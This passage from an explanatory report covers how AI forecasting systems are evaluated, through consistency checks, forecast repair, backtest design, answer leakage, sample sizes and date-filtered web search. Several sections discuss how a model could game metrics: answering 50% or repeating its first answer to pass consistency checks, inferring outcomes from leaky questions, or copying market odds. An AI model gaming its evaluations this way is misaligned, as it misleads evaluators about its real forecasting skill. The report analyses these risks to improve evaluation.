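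A ministry will probably be choosing among several good models, rather than between a very small Llama model and the best one available. A correlation that depends on the wide gap between weak and strong models may not help it choose.

### Nine agents and a reviewing model

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares forecasters that are much closer in ability. In 2026 the company, which sells AI forecasts, tested nine agents built on leading models on 1,430 yes-or-no questions from its backtest, BTF-3. Each agent spent several minutes and read dozens of pages per question. Even with that many questions, Brier scores could distinguish only 22 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical confidence. Four agents just behind the leader had scores within 0.004 of one another.

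FutureSearch argues that ordinary logical checks no longer help, because they catch only very bad forecasters and leading agents rarely fail them outright. An agent that researches a question at length may well reach nearly the same view however the question is worded. But the company gives no failure rates, and other evidence suggests that models still fail such checks. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (the root-mean-square gap). GPT-5.1 is older than most of FutureSearch's agents and may have researched each question less thoroughly, so both findings could be correct.

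FutureSearch is interested in inconsistencies that don't break any law of probability. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Since 7% is less than 8%, the forecasts pass the Consequence check. But together they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 87.5% chance that Austria is among those it invades. A sensible editor would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot.

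A language model does this editing for FutureSearch. It groups related questions into themes, looks for forecasts that don't make sense together, and revises them. It works in date order, so each revision uses only questions that the agent could already have seen. FutureSearch measures an agent's inconsistency by how far the model moved the agent's forecasts, in percentage points per question. The average was 0.96 points for the agent built on Claude Opus 5, which was also the most accurate of the nine agents tested, and 2.04 for the one built on Claude Sonnet 5, which was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

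That figure depends heavily on the agents at the two ends. Both measures put Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 last, so a rank correlation of 0.85 for all nine agents implies about 0.68 for the seven in between. That is below the 0.79 or so needed for significance at the usual 5% level with seven agents. FutureSearch reasonably points out that accuracy doesn't reliably rank these seven either, so nobody should expect the two rankings to match exactly. But these are the agents that a buyer would most need another measure to compare.

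The consistency measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs, against 22 for the Brier score, and FutureSearch presents this as an advantage. The result shows that the company can measure consistency precisely, but not that consistency is better at identifying the more accurate agent. The average length of the agents' answers might separate all 36 pairs, but that wouldn't make it a measure of forecasting skill. The Brier score couldn't separate at least four of the pairs that consistency did, so the data can't confirm that the more consistent agent in each of those pairs was the better forecaster.

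### What the reviewing model measures

The result is hard to interpret because the reviewing model decides which forecasts are inconsistent, and that can itself require forecasting. A program can check whether two numbers add up to 100%, but it takes some knowledge of Europe to see that 7% for Austria is too high, given 8% for the whole continent outside Ukraine. FutureSearch says that noticing this requires no forecasting talent, which is fair for Austria. If the question had been about Estonia, though, the reviewing model would have had to estimate how likely Russia was to choose Estonia over other countries.

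If the reviewing model is a good forecaster and moves an agent's forecasts towards its own, the size of the change measures how far the agent is from a good forecaster. This distance would correlate with accuracy even if consistency had nothing to do with accuracy. ForecastBench's provisional score has a similar weakness, because it rewards agreement with the crowd. The reviewing model's training data might also have included some of the outcomes, and reviewing the questions in date order doesn't prevent this.

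A control experiment could separate the two explanations. The same model would review each forecast without seeing any related questions, and the evaluators would again record how far it moved the forecast. If those movements predicted accuracy just as well, the reviewing model's own estimate would be enough to explain the result. If they predicted it less well, the comparison between related questions would be adding predictive information.

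FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the answer, because FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* advertises the same repair step as a feature for customers. The company also chose the questions, the agents and the definition of inconsistency, so someone else needs to replicate the finding. This is no reason to dismiss the numbers, and the company has published reservations about them and an online tool for inspecting the individual changes.

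### Repairing forecasts by formula

If inconsistency makes forecasts worse, removing it should make them better. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, writes a logically related one, and asks a language model for a probability on each. It then replaces the two probabilities with the coherent pair that would earn the trader in the arbitrage metric its largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new probability for the original question.

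The system can repair its own repaired answers, but each extra round multiplies the number of model calls. The researchers estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, so they tested only a few combinations. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds.

| Check used for the repair | Violation on that check, before and after | Average violation on all ten checks | Brier score |
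|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.036 to 0.003, and 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The repairs made the model more consistent on the checks they used, but Paleka and colleagues concluded that the repairs did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. The individual results were more mixed. Negation repair cut negation violations by almost 90%, but the violation on Cond more than doubled and the Brier score got worse. ExpEvidence repair reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score. The researchers had expected this repair to help, because it makes the forecast take account of another event that might matter, but they regarded the evidence as unclear.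 The results have no confidence intervals, and a difference of 0.012 could be partly chance.

Negation repair can make a forecast worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem about repairing incoherent forecasts, because the theorem guarantees a lower total loss across both answers, while ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question. If a model forecasts the original questions better than their negations, the repair will worsen the better answer by mixing it with the worse one.

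Negation repair may also have pushed some forecasts towards 50%. Violations rose on But, Cond and CondCond, the three checks that a forecaster fails by giving 50% to every question. But they also rose on And and AndOr, which such a forecaster passes, so a shift towards 50% can't be the whole explanation.

### Repairing forecasts by judgment

The repairs in FutureSearch's study improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031. Four of the gains were individually statistically significant. The other five could be noise, and the nine results are not independent, since the agents answered the same questions and their forecasts went through the same reviewing process. FutureSearch found that less consistent agents tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. A gain of 0.003 would be hard to notice in ordinary use, but it is about the difference between second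 and fourth place in the company's ranking. The average gain was 0.0048 on the forecasts that the reviewing model changed.

ArbitrageForecaster works only with numbers, which don't show which of two conflicting forecasts is wrong, so its formula moves both. FutureSearch's reviewing model can identify 7% for Austria as the mistake and leave the other forecast almost unchanged. FutureSearch's review also compares forecasts on existing questions that the agents had researched carefully, whereas ArbitrageForecaster uses a weak model's forecasts on questions written for the repair. The review changes relatively few forecasts because, according to FutureSearch, most of the benchmark questions have no related questions to compare.

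These differences mean that the two results don't conflict, and that FutureSearch's gains may come from getting a second opinion about the world, with the inconsistency only used to choose which forecasts to review. That could still be useful, since the review costs a few dollars for a whole benchmark run, compared with a few thousand for the agents' original research.

Yuan and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by comparing several repairs on the same forecasts. They began with GPT-5.1's answers to questions from ForecastBench. For each question, a language model wrote three kinds of related questions: its negation, alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 answered those too and explained its reasoning. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the answers and explanations and revise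 the probability for each question.

The test contained 243 questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and 1,344 based on data series. Lower numbers are better in both columns of the table. The violations shown involve negations and sets of alternatives.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
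| Nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Standard recalibration | +1.7% | +28% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of these methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy slightly and the other reduced it. The most accurate method left some inconsistency. An evaluator who ranked these five sets of forecasts by consistency alone would have placed the least accurate set in a tie for first.

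Averaging ten runs, which uses no logical relations, achieved about 70% of the trained model's improvement. Much of the benefit of repairing forecasts may therefore come from reducing random variation. The paraphrase repair in ArbitrageForecaster, which averages answers to different wordings of a question, could have helped for the same reason.

When Yuan and colleagues trained their model without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for the nearest consistent numbers. They illustrate why with forecasts that give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse. A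 forecaster can't tell which case applies from the numbers alone, but might be able to from the evidence behind each forecast.

An untrained model still failed to make good use of this opportunity, so asking a language model to make forecasts agree doesn't guarantee an improvement. FutureSearch's reviewing process may work better because its model is stronger, because it leaves more forecasts unchanged, or because its instructions are better. The published comparisons don't show which of these explanations is correct.

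### Checking how a model changes its mind

Researchers have also begun to test language models for coherence over time. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' forecasts had the martingale property, under which the expected change in a forecast is always zero. They gave six models forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, estimated the probability expressed at each stage of the reasoning.

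The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts each change in probability from the probability before it. For a rational forecaster, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to move up relative to low ones, so the model's reasoning reinforces its existing view. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope on the forecasting questions was positive in all 18 combinations of model and instructions, and averaged 0.037. At that slope, a forecast of 80% would on average move about two percentage points further upwards at each step than a forecast of 20%.

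Combinations with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. On the forecasting questions, combinations with a slope near zero scored slightly better than 0.25, and those with a slope of 0.04 scored slightly worse. Someone who always says 50% would score 0.25, so these were poor forecasters, and the relationship might not hold among good ones. In a third of the combinations, the researchers told the model to stick to its first opinion, though they also ran analyses that allowed for the effect of the instructions. They did not demonstrate a relationship between slope and accuracy for the decisions about scientific papers.

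Their experiment covered only a model's own reasoning, without new outside evidence. A ministry that updates a forecast every month cares more about whether the model reacts correctly to news. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to agents that revise their beliefs over successive rounds of a task, and corrects for noisy measurements. If a reading of the agent's belief is too high by chance, the next change will look too low, which pushes the slope downwards and can hide entrenchment. The correction uses the reading from the previous round, whose error is separate. If the readings in the study by He and colleagues contained the same kind of noise, their slopes would be underestimates.

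A model's belief can drift even without any news. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property for a model that repeatedly answers a question with its earlier answers as context. Those answers contain no new evidence about the world, so the model's probability shouldn't move systematically as they accumulate.

### Consistency as a training target

A developer can calculate a consistency score on the day it trains a model, so the score is a tempting training target. Paleka and colleagues suggest training models to reduce their consistency violations, but they warn that a model could learn to score well without forecasting any better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimize for it. For instance, a model trained to pass Negation and Paraphrase could learn to answer 50% more often, and one trained not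 to revise its forecasts predictably could learn to repeat its first answer.

Early evidence suggested that improvements on one check don't necessarily extend to others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Its rate of serious negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on conditional probabilities. The researchers didn't consider the latter increase significant. They changed the model's instructions rather than its training. ArbitrageForecaster's negation repair had a similar result.

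Training a model to forecast can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster-8B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. On the checks designed by Paleka and colleagues, its arbitrage violations were 15% lower than those of the model it started from. Violations fell by 75% on the And check and 67% on the Consequence check, but rose on the negation check. If better forecasting makes models more consistent, consistency can be a useful sign of skill, but training a model to be consistent won't necessarily make it forecast better.

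Yuan and colleagues' training method partly protects against empty consistency because it gives roughly equal weight to three goals: a good Brier score on questions with known outcomes, fewer logical violations, and staying close to the original forecasts. A model that answered 50% to everything would do badly on the first and third. Their results therefore support training for consistency together with accuracy, but they don't show that consistency would be enough when there are no outcomes to learn from.

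The method may be useful where outcomes are scarce. Most of the related questions had no recorded outcomes, so the model learned from them only through the other two goals. A developer could try the same with forecasts for 2036, training on outcomes for questions that resolve soon and on consistency for the rest. But the test questions resolved within months, so the 9.3% improvement provides little evidence about whether the benefits would extend to ten-year forecasts.

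Paleka and colleagues propose making the training target harder to exploit by choosing checks at random, or by having a second AI system look for questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself. They expect that a model would struggle to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world. That seems plausible, but a consistent picture can still be false, and a model could become very good at keeping its forecasts in line with a false one.

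A buyer has a related problem even if nobody has trained a model for consistency. Suppose one company repairs its forecasts before delivering them and another delivers its model's original answers. The first company's forecasts will look better on a consistency check because the repair removed the violations, but the experiment with GPT-5.1 shows that they could still be less accurate. To learn much about the models from a difference in consistency, the ministry would have to ask for both companies' unrepaired forecasts on questions that neither had seen. It would still need outcomes to find out whether the repaired forecasts are better.

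## How backtests are built and what they show

Backtests can draw on a large supply of questions that have already resolved. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) took its test questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket alone. A backtest can score a new model on such questions within hours, provided its organisers can ensure that the model doesn't know the answers when it makes its forecasts.

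### From an as-of date to a score

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes each step of building a backtest called FABench. Its designers first chose an as-of date of July 1, 2026, which was after the models' stated training cutoffs and early enough that the events being forecast had happened by the time of the test.

They then needed questions that someone could have asked on that date. An AI agent read calendars published before July 1 and listed the official statistics, company results and central bank decisions due afterwards. A template turned each one into a question, such as whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. A fixed rule set the threshold, so nobody could choose it based on the actual result. The agent also searched for one-off events such as elections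 and drug approvals. Another 33 of the 287 questions came from Polymarket markets that were open on July 1.

The third step was to limit the evidence to what people had published before the as-of date. The second quarter had already ended by July 1, for example, but the UK's statistics office didn't publish its growth estimate until August 13, so that estimate had to be excluded. FABench built an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before July 1, along with Wikipedia articles as they stood on that day. It also allowed live web searches with a filter to remove later information, which is harder to get right.

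Each agent researched every question and gave a probability, which the designers compared with the recorded outcome. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had an average Brier score of about 0.173. The same model scored about 0.209 without research.

Always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when most questions resolve the same way. Li and colleagues tested four Claude models on their more recent questions, without letting the models search, and the scores were between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. This comparison is slightly harsh, since nobody knows that share in advance, but it shows that the models' forecasts were less informative than a comparison with 0.25 would suggest.

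The market price on the as-of date is a more demanding standard, because it is a human forecast based on the information available at the time. FABench has market prices for 54 of its questions, taken about a minute before the as-of date. Six of the eight agents scored close to the market, between 1.8 points below it and 2.7 points above it on a 0-to-100 scale derived from the Brier score. Without research, all eight models did worse than the market.

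### Questions that reveal their answers

A backtest can include only questions whose answers are known, and this can reveal the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 could include this question because she died in 2022. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have been known yet.

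The health ministry's question about an influenza pandemic by the end of 2036 would have the opposite problem. If a backtest run in 2030 included it, the answer would have to be "yes", because the question can't resolve "no" until the end of 2036. The forecaster could infer this only if it recognized that it was in a backtest, but an instruction to treat a past date as today makes that fairly obvious.

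Halawi and colleagues collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of them had resolved early in a way that revealed the answer. One of these asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

If a forecaster that would normally average 0.15 on the affected questions deduced the answers instead, its overall score would improve by about 0.006 on the first dataset and 0.015 on the second. Leading agents' scores often differ by less than that. The ranking might stay the same if every forecaster used the shortcut equally, but some models may be better at detecting it than others.

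The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. If a question has a deadline, that deadline must usually have passed, even if the event happened early. This rule would keep the ministry's question out of any backtest before 2037. The as-of date should also come after the model's training cutoff, so a backtest of a new model can cover only the few months since that cutoff.

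Questions generated from news articles have a different weakness, which is that their wording can give away the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions that Dai and colleagues had generated this way. DeBERTa received no documents and had no knowledge of the events, so it could rely only on patterns in the wording. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. On questions with four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, its accuracy reached 80%. Its accuracy was much lower on questions that people had written, at 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

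The patterns exist because journalists mostly report things that happened. One generated question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Before the event, a sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero. But nobody would have thought of the question unless a body had been found there, so a forecaster that knows where the questions come from should answer "yes". Paleka, Goel and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of such overly specific questions, though they acknowledge this is subjective.

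Questions generated from news articles can also leave out surprises. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the answer is zero, but there would be few later articles about the company to generate that question from.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues swapped names and places, which helps, but the questions can still be implausibly specific. FABench uses calendars published before the as-of date, which is a better solution for scheduled events, but its designers could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions in its first release.

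### Copied forecasts and lucky bets

A forecaster can match human performance by copying human forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point to a Manifold question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model with access to their forecasts through its training data or a search engine could repeat them and appear to forecast as well as the crowd.

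FABench blocks known prediction-market sites to try to prevent this. For ambitious tests, Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest instead showing the forecaster the market price and measuring how much it can improve on that price. This suits someone who wants to trade on a market, but blocking the sites is more useful to the ministry because most of its questions have no market price to copy. Blocking may not hide the odds completely, since news articles sometimes quote them.

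Backtests are also vulnerable to forecasters that bet everything on the outcome of one event, such as an election. Paleka, Goel and colleagues analyze this effect using a hidden coin toss. If the hidden coin lands heads, every coin in a long series has a two-thirds chance of heads. Otherwise, each has a one-third chance. An honest forecaster who can't see the hidden coin gives a 50% chance of heads for every toss. One gambler always gives heads a two-thirds chance, and another always gives it a one-third chance.

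Under the logarithmic score, where higher is better, the honest forecaster averages −0.69 per toss. The gambler who guessed the hidden coin correctly averages −0.64, and the gambler who guessed wrong averages −0.87. Gambling is worse on average, but over a long enough series, one of the gamblers will almost certainly come first and the honest forecaster second.

Questions that cover the same few months are especially likely to depend on the same event. All of FABench's questions have the same as-of date, for example, so a war or financial crisis in the summer of 2026 could have affected many of the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend running several backtests over separate periods, each with its own as-of date. If only the resolution dates differ, the outcome of the same election could still be unknown to the forecaster in every test.

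### Frozen pages and replayed news

FutureSearch's series of backtests avoids one kind of leakage by saving the evidence in advance. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced the first edition, BTF-1, in *Bench to the Future*. When they wrote each question, they saved tens of thousands of web pages for it. Because these pages were saved before the event, they can't contain its outcome.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, BTF-2. Its questions date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. The researchers started with 1,499 questions and removed 82, including any that had ambiguous rules or an answer that could be known before the question was asked.

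Saving pages in advance means someone must plan each new edition before the events happen. Older editions also expire as models are trained on more recent data. When Liptay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, it seemed to know things about the questions that nobody could have known in October 2025.

| Backtest | Questions | As-of date | Evidence available to the forecaster |
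|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-1 | 299 | 2025 | Tens of thousands of saved web pages per question |
| BTF-2 | 1,417 | October 2025 | About 10,100 saved web pages per question |
| BTF-3 | 2,386 | Late April and May 2026 | Tens of thousands of saved web pages per question |
| Hindcast | 216 | Mostly January 31, 2026 | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments |
| FutureSim | 330 | Each day from December 24, 2025 to late March 2026 | 7.4 million news articles, released by date |
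| FABench | 287 | July 1, 2026 | 20 million news pages, Wikipedia and filtered web searches |

Most of these tests collect one forecast per question. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) instead replays three months of news one day at a time. Each day the agent can read newly released articles, learn the answers to questions that have resolved, and revise its other forecasts. This is closer to how a ministry would use a model it consulted every month.

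FutureSim's questions don't list possible answers, so an agent proposes up to five of its own and gives each a probability. Its score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. For example, giving 60% to the right answer and 20% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.80. An agent that gives no answer scores 0, and one that gives 100% to a wrong answer scores −1.

The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, gave the right answer the highest probability on 25% of the questions. Some agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had negative scores, worse than leaving every question blank. Even the GPT-5.5 agent was often overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%.

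For a few questions, Goel and colleagues could compare GPT-5.5's forecasts with Polymarket prices over time. The model was ahead of the market on the winner of the Super Bowl, but did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a UK constituency election. When it forecast Nepal's next prime minister, its revisions lagged the market's. These examples are too few to show which is the better forecaster.

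### Whether Hindcast brings hindsight back

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) built its backtest from Polymarket markets and an archive of Reddit. It started with 3,427 markets that had resolved "yes" or "no". A language model searched the archive for evidence on both sides of each question and graded how strongly the results supported the side that had won. The final set has 106 "yes" and 110 "no" markets, all selected from those graded "strong".

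The researchers wanted to test whether searching Reddit helps a forecaster, which they could only do with markets that Reddit users had discussed. But choosing markets by the evidence for the winning side uses knowledge of the outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* criticises the resulting set for favouring questions that the archive already answers.

Suppose the posts about each of ten markets justify an 80% forecast of "yes", and two of the ten resolve "no". If a backtest includes only markets with strong evidence for the side that won, it keeps the eight that resolved "yes" and drops the other two. On all ten markets, a forecaster who says 80% would have an average Brier score of 0.16, and one who says 100% would do worse, at 0.20. On the remaining eight, they would average 0.04 and zero, so the selection makes the overconfident forecaster look more skilled.

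This probably simplifies what happened. The final label describes the overall quality of the evidence, so some markets with strong evidence for the losing side may have remained. The test was also far from trivial for the small models that Ye and colleagues used, the best of which was right 73% of the time. A grader not told which side won could avoid the problem by measuring how much relevant discussion the archive contained.

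Searching Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models, but the selection makes this result hard to interpret. If the markets are in the test because Reddit had evidence for the right answer, some improvement is to be expected. On entertainment questions, searching did more harm than good, and this finding is more convincing because the selection should have worked against it. Most of these questions were about whether a song would reach number one, and most resolved "no", but the models treated fans' excitement as evidence that the song would succeed.

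Ye and colleagues set each as-of date to one day before the market closed or, if the market closed after their archive ended, to the archive's last day, January 31, 2026. Most markets closed after that day, and the median gap between the as-of date and the close was 23 days. Predicting the result one day before the close is a weak test of longer-range forecasting because many questions are nearly settled by then. If a market closed early because the event had happened, a date set relative to the close also depends on the outcome.

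### How many questions a comparison needs

A forecaster's score depends heavily on which questions are in the test, so evaluators compare two forecasters on the same questions and calculate the difference between their scores on each one. In FutureSearch's results for BTF-3, for example, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 (95% confidence interval 0.113 to 0.128), and FutureSearch's own system, which combines several agents' forecasts, scored 0.116 (0.109 to 0.123). Comparing them question by question shows a statistically significant difference of about 0.005, even though the intervals overlap. Hard questions hurt both systems' scores, and taking the difference on each question removes much of that shared effect.

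If the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of s, the average difference over n independent questions has a standard error of s/√n. A true difference of d is twice the standard error when n = 4s²/d², so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

The value of s depends on how similarly the two forecasters behave. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the company's system led the best single agent by 0.010 over 1,810 questions, with a margin of error of about ±0.003. When Liptay and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,417 BTF-2 questions, the margin of error was roughly ±0.0095. Scaling up or down from these two results gives approximately how many questions a given difference would need to just reach significance.

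| Difference in score | At the spread seen in the BTF-3 comparison | At the spread seen in the BTF-2 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 40 | 320 |
| 0.010 | 160 | 1,300 |
| 0.005 | 650 | 5,100 |
| 0.001 | 16,000 | 130,000 |

An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about twice as many questions. The numbers would be higher still if the questions depended on one another.

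Liptay and colleagues say that BTF-2 can detect differences of 0.004, which is optimistic for most comparisons. Their narrowest margin, 0.0045, is between their best system and an average of four agents. Among the agents built on different companies' models, Opus 4.6 led each of the other three by around 0.01, which was enough to show that it was better.

BTF-3 is more precise. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine systems FutureSearch lists, 29 differ significantly. The 0.005 gap between Opus 5 and the company's own system, which includes Opus 5's forecasts, is significant, but a gap of the same size between Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could be chance. In an earlier comparison on about 1,900 questions, Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005. If that were the true difference, confirming it would take around 200,000 questions.

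Small differences in Brier score can represent useful improvements. Liptay and colleagues calculate that a gain of 0.010 is equivalent to a ten-point advantage on every question. That is the gap between a forecaster who is always ten percentage points from the true probability and one who is always exactly right. A forecaster who is usually 20 points off would achieve the same gain by getting less than three points closer.

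By these standards, FABench's 54 market questions are too few to show that an agent beats the market. Even at the smaller spread in the table, the margin of error would be about ±0.017, and the best agent's lead was only slightly larger. An agent and a market probably disagree more than two similar AI systems do, which would widen the margin.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a backtest, a developer can compare a model's old and new instructions on the same questions, which isn't possible when the instructions change during a live tournament. FutureSearch estimates that a full run of BTF-3, when it had 1,907 questions, cost about $2,000 and returned every score within hours.

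FutureSearch used this to test whether its agents worked better with its own research software or with the software supplied by each model's developer. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 with OpenAI's software, at about four times the cost. Switching to its developer's software made no significant difference to Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, and made it worse by 0.007 at maximum effort. The two versions of Opus 4.8 tied on questions 30 days ahead, but on those 60 days ahead, it scored 0.154 with its developer's software and about 0.145 or better with FutureSearch's (lower is better). A single average score would not show this difference, which would matter to a ministry interested in long-range forecasts.

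To separate research from judgment, Liptay and colleagues replaced the models' own research with summaries prepared in advance. Opus 4.6's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's improved slightly, from 0.143 to 0.141. Opus 4.6's lead therefore seems to have come from finding better information rather than using the same information better.

People can also use the saved research to look for mistakes in reasoning. One question asked whether Brazil's lower house would approve a stalled recycling bill by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 gave it a 30% chance, largely because previous votes had been scheduled and never held. It made 17 searches about the bill but none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was due to host in November. FutureSearch's stronger system recognised that the summit gave the government a reason to act, and estimated the chance at 70%. The house approved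 the bill 12 days before the summit began.

One such outcome doesn't prove that 70% was the better forecast. Liptay and colleagues tried to limit hindsight bias by choosing some cases because the stronger system had done better on them, instead of reviewing only the worst misses. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's least successful forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. They judged most of the rest to be good forecasts.

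### From backtests to live tournaments

A developer who keeps adjusting a system to improve its score on one set of questions may end up with one that does well only on those questions. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of their best system's lead on BTF-2. For the same reason, FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the final test.

FutureSearch's live results show that a system developed on backtests can also do well on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In the summer of 2026, the company reported that its bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's main tournament for AI forecasters. In the latest standings on the company's website, the bot is second of 284, with 5,784 points to the leader's 5,803. On ForecastBench, FutureSearch's best entry is 19th of 506, with 67.6 on the 0-to-100 scale, compared with 69.5 for the leader.

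This doesn't show that a backtest ranks forecasters in the right order, which would require entering many systems in both kinds of test and comparing the rankings. FutureSearch says that it did this for an earlier edition and that the rankings were similar. Wildman and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their findings suggested the backtest could produce results comparable to live forecasts. BTF-1 had 299 questions, enough to confirm only fairly large differences. Epoch AI also publishes BTF-3 scores, but it takes them from FutureSearch's website, so they are not an independent check.

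Liptay and colleagues also argue for backtesting on the grounds that agents using BTF-2's saved pages forecast more accurately than agents with access to the live web. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison involves different models and research methods, and because a backtest that leaked outcomes would also produce unusually accurate forecasts.

Short live tournaments are too noisy to settle the matter. Metaculus starts a new round of its MiniBench series every two weeks. In 11 rounds between June and October 2026, FutureSearch's bot came first three times, but it also finished 10th of 178 and 17th of 407. The competition and the bot may both have changed during those months, but even a good forecaster's rank will vary a lot on small sets of questions.

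Claims that AI has matched the best human forecasters have often relied on backtests. In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), Phan and colleagues claimed that their system had beaten the Metaculus crowd on 177 resolved questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The system led only after they recalibrated its probabilities, and the lead was far too small to be significant on so few questions. Liptay and colleagues note that other researchers have documented leakage in the system's approach. In live forecasting at the time, however, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat every bot in the earlier seasons of its AI tournament.

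The live results have since improved. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had likely matched superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) on ForecastBench. In that summer's Metaculus Cup, where people and bots answered the same questions, laertes, an entrant that also leads the bot-only tournament, came first. FutureSearch's bot scored above the third-placed human. A Cup score is the sum of points across questions, which favours a bot that answers all of them over a person who answers only some. In a separate contest on financial questions, at most one person scored higher than FutureSearch's bot.

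## How outcomes leak through web search

A model's training data stops months before most of the events it forecasts, so forecasting systems usually search the web for recent polls, prices and announcements. But in a backtest, the outcome is already online, often in the first search result, so the organisers have to limit the search to what someone could have found on the as-of date.

The easiest way to limit a search to pages from before a given date is to use the search engine's own date filter. Google accepts "before:" and a date in the search, and DuckDuckGo offers a choice of date range. These filters use the date the search engine has recorded for a page, but the forecaster reads the page as it is today, so later information can get through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

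### How later information gets past a date filter

El Lahib and colleagues took resolved questions from Metaculus and used the day each question opened as its as-of date. One question, from November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database of missile launches that had first appeared in 2017, but its editors had since updated it to include launches through 2023.

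Some pages change every day by design. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, give the example of Yahoo Finance's tables of past share prices, which gain new rows but keep the same address and an old date. They asked an agent how high Apple's share price would go on January 23, 2026. With unrestricted web access, it gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs. When a filter removed pages with later information, its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40.

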